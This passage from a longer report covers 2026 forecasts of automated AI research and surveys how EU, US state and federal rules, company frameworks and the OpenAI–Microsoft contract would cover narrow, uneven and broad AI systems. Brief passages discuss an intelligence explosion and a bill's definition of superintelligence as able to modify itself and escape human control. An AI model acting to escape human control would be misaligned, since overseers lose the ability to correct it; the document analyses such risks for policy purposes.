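These dates changed a lot in 2026. Lee reports that by April, Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected that milestone in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. If they are right, AI might be superhuman at AI research for only a few months before it is superhuman at nearly everything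 else.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. Kwa's main criticism is that the larger model depends far too much on the parameter that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

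A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose AI needs 20 more doublings and the next one takes 3.6 months. If they all take that long, the 20 doublings take six years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take under three years, and if each takes 10% more, about 17. Researchers could easily miss a difference of 10% between one doubling and the next.

Kwa leaves out time horizons and models the efficiency of AI software directly:

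$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

Here *S* is the efficiency of the software, *L* is human labor, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, so automating 99% of tasks has the same effect as multiplying the staff by 100. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labor and computing power help, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder. As computing power and efficiency grow, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve but never reaches 100%.

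The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. He considers this conservative because the model excludes superhuman research taste and full automation.

But his assumptions also imply that computing power matters more than labor. With α at 0.25, near the middle of his range, a hundredfold increase in effective labor makes research only about 3.2 times more productive. The software also can't improve at an ever faster rate on a fixed number of computers. With mid-range values for the other parameters too, including β at 0.6, a tenfold gain in efficiency would speed up research by about a quarter through extra automation, but the growing difficulty of finding improvements would cut the pace to a quarter of what it was. Together, these effects would slow progress to roughly a third of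 its earlier rate. Progress slows by varying amounts across his whole range of values, so sustaining it in his model requires more chips or more people.

Both models therefore show that AI could do nearly all AI research within about a decade, but they differ on what could follow. In the AI Futures Model, better research taste might be enough to produce superintelligence quickly, a possibility that Kwa's model does not include.

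### Why AI research is a special case

A superhuman AI researcher might be able to improve other kinds of AI, which a superhuman codebreaker can't do. If a company had AI that was superhuman at designing and training AI but poor at everything else, the company could presumably use it to build a general system. Superintelligence in one field would then have come before AGI, but the gap might last only months.

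The length of the gap depends on how AGI is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues require long-term memory storage, an AI design problem that a superhuman researcher might solve quickly. Metaculus requires assembling a model car, which also takes suitable hardware. A definition based on doing most jobs would require training data from workplaces that have never recorded what their workers know.

The loop could also be weak. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into stages. Better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. A bottleneck at any stage would slow the whole loop. More labor doesn't help much if testing each idea takes a month on a large computer cluster, and some algorithms may prove useful only in models too large to train today.

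Davidson thinks the evidence from 2026 strongly supports the first stage but only slightly supports the second. AI roughly doubled the pace of progress without running out of computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the view that bottlenecks would stop the process early. Bottlenecks could still appear later, however. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

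### METR's findings at Anthropic

The evidence that changed these forecasts came from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes their conclusion that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

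The uncertainty is wide. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It found an acceleration of 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

Lifland and colleagues translate the findings into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Even their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that by November. In Kwa's equation, with α at 0.25 and no extra computing power, progress 1.7 times as fast requires about eight times as much effective labor, which means AI would be doing around 88% of the research tasks. Kwa had assumed 25% to 50% for January. Either automation advanced very quickly, labor matters more than he assumed, or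 METR's estimate is too high.

Ajeya Cotra, whose own dates for automated AI research ran from about 2028 to 2031, calculated in November that extending the acceleration would produce superintelligence within a year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes clear that this result assumes the acceleration compounds, and a single measured speed-up can't establish that it will.

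### Time horizons and real research

In the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different methods, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

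METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures horizons mostly on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. The tasks are also self-contained, so the human times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of an employee who already knows the project.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks METR's benchmark has misled forecasters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares it with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that AI can finish 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's trend gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the real figure at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the real figure at Google (about 9 minutes).

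Those figures depend heavily on the 80% requirement. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, yet they could be relied on only for very short ones. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks may have been impossible, and no improvement in AI would raise the score on those. The agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models, so even their programming was uneven.

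Unreliable agents can still speed up research if people can quickly tell which results to keep. In a small experiment reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned researchers one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6. But METR had chosen the task and the program's running time gave an immediate score, so the experiment provides little evidence about research taste.

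### Judgment as the possible bottleneck

The evidence for rapid progress is weakest for research taste, which matters most in the later stages of the AI Futures Model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The near-chance results on TASTE, the test of choosing between research proposals, also suggest that models have weak research taste.

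These results seem inconsistent with part of the November forecast. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the versions of their model that matched METR's findings at Anthropic, AI in the typical version had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. An AI with that much taste would probably have designed at least one useful evaluation. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better than public ones, or faster coding may account for more of the acceleration than it does in the forecast's model.

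Judgment is improving, however. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline above its standard, while those of models a year earlier were clearly below it. Nobody has enough measurements to say how fast judgment is improving. Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI capabilities mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

OpenAI also plans to leave judgment to people for now. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. If AI can't take over those decisions, it might speed up research enormously for years without starting the kind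 of silent explosion that Forethought describes. Superhuman abilities in particular fields would then have plenty of time to change the world before AGI.

### Questions that would separate the views

Forecasters need to ask people directly which event they expect first, because comparing separate forecasts for each event is a poor way to find out. Suppose one milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2028 to 2034, and another at any time from 2030 to 2036. The second milestone's median date is two years later, but if the dates are independent, it still has a 22% chance of coming first. If the same advance in AI research would bring about both, that chance could be close to zero.

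They also need a fixed test for AGI. In the questions below, a single system must score at least 95% in each of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities.

| Question | What a high probability would support |
|---|---|
| Will AI meet the encryption threshold described earlier before any system passes the AGI test? | AI can give governments new strategic power without being general |
| Will American output per hour rise by 5% in a year, with AI as the main cause, before any system passes it? | Uneven AI can transform the economy despite the weak links |
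| If AI replaces all the researchers at a leading AI company, will a system pass the AGI test within a year? | Any period of superhuman AI research without AGI will be short |
| Will AI do that while people still assign every project and each job ends on completion? | Drexler's bounded services can automate AI research without an open-ended agent |

People who disagree about AGI could still agree on some of these answers. Lifland and colleagues would probably give the third question a high probability, since they think AI could surpass both AI researchers and top experts in nearly every field before 2028. An economist might agree but still give the second question a low probability, because factories and hospitals could take longer to change than AI takes to become general. Kwa's model can't be used to answer either question, since it forecasts only how much AI research AI can do.

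## What laws and company rules cover

A law has to apply to particular systems, so lawmakers can't wait for researchers to agree on what AGI means. Most have avoided the term and chosen triggers that are easier to check, such as how much computing power a developer used or how well a model does on a test of hacking ability. Few of these triggers would cover all three of a superhuman narrow system, an uneven general system and a broad tool without autonomy.

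### The EU's test for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies might disagree about whether a model fits that definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train it and it can produce language or turn a written description into images or video.

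The Commission chose 10<sup>23</sup> because it is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By a common estimate, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each piece of text:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of pieces of text. A model with a billion parameters would reach 10<sup>23</sup> after training on about 17 trillion pieces. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and ability, but developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission added the language condition because models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities.

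The numerical test is only a guide. A model that passes it but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not a general-purpose model. The Commission's examples include models for playing chess, predicting the weather, transcribing speech and sharpening images, each trained with ten times the threshold compute. AlphaZero and GenCast would therefore fall outside these rules however good they became. So would the hypothetical codebreaker that passed the encryption threshold. It might well pass the numerical test, since the Commission counts computer code as text, but it can do only one kind of task.

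A general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations faces stricter rules, because the Act presumes it poses a "systemic risk". Its provider has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The Commission can also put smaller models in this category, but only if they are general-purpose. Neither category requires autonomy, so the Act covers a broad tool that only answers questions.

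Another part of the Act sets legal duties for high-risk uses of AI. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives hiring and credit scoring as examples. These duties depend on what people use a program for rather than on how capable it is, so they can apply to a narrow program.

The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. The models that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026 were unreleased, so they might fall under this exception. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

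### Three American states with one definition

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has a similar test for generality but a much higher threshold. It applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed to produce general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The operation count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which Kaplan thinks a limit on perplexity would miss.

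Most of the duties in California's law fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers models that a company never releases.

New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core template. They differ more in enforcement. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures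 Act* requires an independent audit every year from 2028.

The first version of New York's frontier AI law had no test for generality. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), it covered any AI model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. A very large specialized model would have qualified. The governor then negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the new definition came almost word for word from California's law. The change probably made little immediate difference, because hardly anyone spends $100 million on training a single-task system, but it removed the only state rule that could have applied to one.

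All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They list the kinds of conduct that count, including expert-level help with making a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model can give that help just by answering questions, so the laws cover broad tools without autonomy. A cyberattack, however, counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a model found a weakness in a common cipher and a group of people used it to rob banks, the theft would not seem to fit this clause, even though it is one of the most harmful things people could do with such a tool.

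### Biology, from the model to the laboratory

An American executive order of October 2023 took a different approach to specialist models. It required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or proteins (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, observed that biological models would get more oversight than general ones as a result.

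The biological threshold is a rare example of a rule that would have covered a superhuman narrow system because of its field. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, used about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. However, a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations on a mixture of 40% biological sequences and 60% ordinary text would have fallen outside both rules. Biology would have taken up about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 40 times the biological threshold, but the data would not have been primarily biological, and the total would have been below the general threshold.

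President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. No later federal rule has set a compute threshold for biological models. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes two policies that instead apply when someone tries to turn a design into a living thing or a strand of DNA.

The first, from July 2026, restricts dangerous research on biological agents. It applies when scientists plan to make or modify such an agent from a design made on a computer. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even work that might produce new designs, unless a country or organization of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will also convene a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology.

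The other policy, from November 2026, concerns companies that make DNA to order. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers have to check who the customer is and what the sequence could do. These duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the AI's developers.

An advantage of controlling the laboratory step is that the controls can apply whether a dangerous design came from a narrow program, a chatbot or a person. But the rule about suppliers applies only to researchers with federal funding, and a government standards agency has warned that current screening might not recognize a new sequence designed by AI. The approach also works only where harm requires a physical step that someone can supervise, so it doesn't cover stealing a password or breaking a cipher.

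### The classified test for cyber capability

In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that applies to AI models based on what they can do. According to an article on Mondaq, the order was a response to the hacking skills of models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The administration had previously resisted most proposals that might slow down AI companies.

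In the process Levi and colleagues describe, government agencies develop a classified test of advanced cyber skills and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, and release the model to selected partners before the general public. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorize any licensing requirement. Companies that refuse might still miss out on government contracts or early access to federal security resources.

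Of all the American government's rules, this order comes closest to setting a threshold for a named task. A model could cross it while failing most tests of general ability, and wouldn't need to be able to act without supervision. It is less certain that a specialist codebreaking model would qualify, because the government might apply the order only to large general models, as the word "frontier" usually implies, and nobody outside the process knows whether the test includes cryptography. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass or fail it, but also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

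### Company frameworks

AI companies adopted thresholds for dangerous abilities before any law required them. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model had "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. A model reached the same level in AI research if it was as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Neither threshold required the model to be good at anything else.

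Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 included a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 was also about a doubling. This suggests that a company could reach such a threshold before it had any system most researchers would call AGI. The estimate doesn't show that anyone crossed Google DeepMind's threshold, because it concerns another company and a different starting period.

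In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because of what the model might be able to do in one field. The company had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a weapon of mass destruction, but it could no longer rule this out and added the protections as a precaution.

Later documents use similar categories. According to the Congressional Research Service, OpenAI's May 2026 framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments focus on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. It also proposed making developers accountable to a government agency.

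These thresholds work well for uneven general systems, because a single dangerous ability is enough to cross one. State law now gives them some force. In New York, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But the company still chooses the thresholds, and the law requires a framework only for its frontier models. If it built a small, specialized codebreaker, it could choose whether to apply the framework.

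### Proposals that name superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre works, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the signers. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

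This definition excludes every superhuman system that existed in 2026, partly by design, since the statement also praises the benefits of AI tools. It doesn't mention autonomy, so it would cover a machine that outperformed everyone at nearly everything but only answered questions. Aguirre's own plan might allow that machine as a general oracle. The statement would also be hard to enforce as written, because an agency can't test for superintelligence before a company has built it. The agency would need lower thresholds to tell when a company was getting close.

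A month earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit AI trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to a testing program at the Department of Energy before releasing it. The requirement applies regardless of how general the AI is, so it would include a specialized system trained with that many operations.

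The bill also defines artificial superintelligence, which the testing program would monitor for. To qualify, a system must work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people across most domains, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. A system that anyone could easily modify to have these properties also counts. Apart from the self-modification requirement, this definition is much closer to what OpenAI and Google DeepMind call AGI than to what Bostrom calls superintelligence. A system that only equaled people in most domains could qualify if it met the other two requirements.

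Congress has not passed the bill. The Congressional Research Service reported in mid-November 2026 that no federal law had established broad powers to regulate AI.

### The AGI clause in a business contract

The AGI label has had its clearest legal effect in contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft. Their earlier agreements limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to object. Under the terms they announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI.

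OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would also keep its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products ran until 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner. Under these terms, Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived would not by itself have ended the payments.

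The announcement didn't explain how the panel would recognize AGI. A model that proved famous theorems and broke codes could earn a great deal of money without meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter. News reports in 2024 described an earlier test that defined AGI as AI able to earn about $100 billion in profit. A superhuman program for designing drugs might in principle have passed that test without being general. Two panels using these definitions could disagree by years about when AGI arrived, and the difference could be worth billions of dollars.

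### Coverage by type of system

The table shows whether each rule or proposal would apply to the three kinds of system.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Superhuman narrow system | Uneven general system | Broad tool without autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Generality, with 10<sup>23</sup> operations as a guide | No | Yes | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Foundation model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough |
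| 2023 US order (revoked) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for mainly biological data | Yes, if large enough; much sooner in biology | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough |
| 2026 US biology policies | Dangerous laboratory work or an order for DNA | Only the laboratory step | Only the laboratory step | Only the laboratory step |
| June 2026 US order (voluntary) | Score on a classified cyber test | Possibly, if it is a hacking system | Yes, if strong enough at hacking | Yes, if strong enough at hacking |
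| Company frameworks | Named dangerous abilities | Only if the company chooses | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing program (proposed) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if large enough |
| Hawley–Blumenthal definition of superintelligence | Autonomy, human-level breadth and possible escape from control | No | Only if it has all three | Only if someone could easily give it all three |
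| *Statement on Superintelligence* (proposed) | Far better than everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | No | Yes, if it is that capable |
| OpenAI–Microsoft terms of October 2025 | Panel confirms AGI | No | Depends on the panel | Probably not, if the panel requires autonomy |

Laws and company rules cover uneven general systems best, mainly because most of the rules were written when large language models were the most capable AI. The biggest gap is for superhuman narrow systems outside biology.

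### Arguments about generality as a trigger

The main reason to keep a test for generality is that most specialist software is harmless. Nobody would benefit if a company that improves weather forecasts or sharpens photographs had to write a plan to prevent catastrophes. Unnecessary rules do harm even in riskier fields. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that overreaching regulation could slow American biomedical research, but also that weak rules could permit catastrophic misuse.

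A general model also needs more scrutiny because nobody can list everything people might do with it. The developer of a chess program knows that people will use it for chess, but the developer of a language model may discover only after training that it is good at finding software flaws. The strongest results of 2026 in mathematics and security mostly came from models that were probably broad, so a rule for general models would have covered most of the systems that worried governments that year.

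However, this depends on general models staying ahead in the dangerous fields, and in biology they often aren't ahead. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that purpose-built tools still beat large foundation models on specific tasks. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends that the government itself test the most advanced biological design tools, including noncommercial ones. A university laboratory could release such a tool without coming near the revenue or compute thresholds in state law.

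It is not yet clear how dangerous these tools are. NTI also finds that biological models still do badly on cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses. The Congressional Research Service adds that a design might not work when made in a laboratory. These are good reasons not to restrict every biological model, but they don't justify leaving all of them untested.

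Compute thresholds also become less effective as better training methods let developers get the same ability from less computing power. Suppose an ability takes 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today and the requirement halves every year. After three years, a developer could reach it with 10<sup>26</sup>, and any further improvement would put the model outside the state laws. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the leading ones, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need another law. But that passage also refers only to foundation models. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity would miss specialist systems too, since a program that doesn't predict text has no comparable score.

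A government could keep the broad duties for general models and add a short list of dangerous tasks, with duties for any system that can do one of them. Each task would need the details described earlier, such as a success rate, a cost and a limit on human help. The hard part would be deciding who has to run the tests, since making every software company test for every danger would bring back the burden that the generality test avoids.

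The 2023 order used training data as an easy way to narrow the group of models it covered. This works fairly well in biology, where a model that designs proteins has usually learned from protein sequences. It would work less well for encryption, because a codebreaking program could learn from the same papers and proofs as any other mathematics program. A rule for encryption might therefore have to cover every system that is very good at proving theorems. Some harmless mathematics software would then need testing, but the rule would still not apply to weather models or chess programs.
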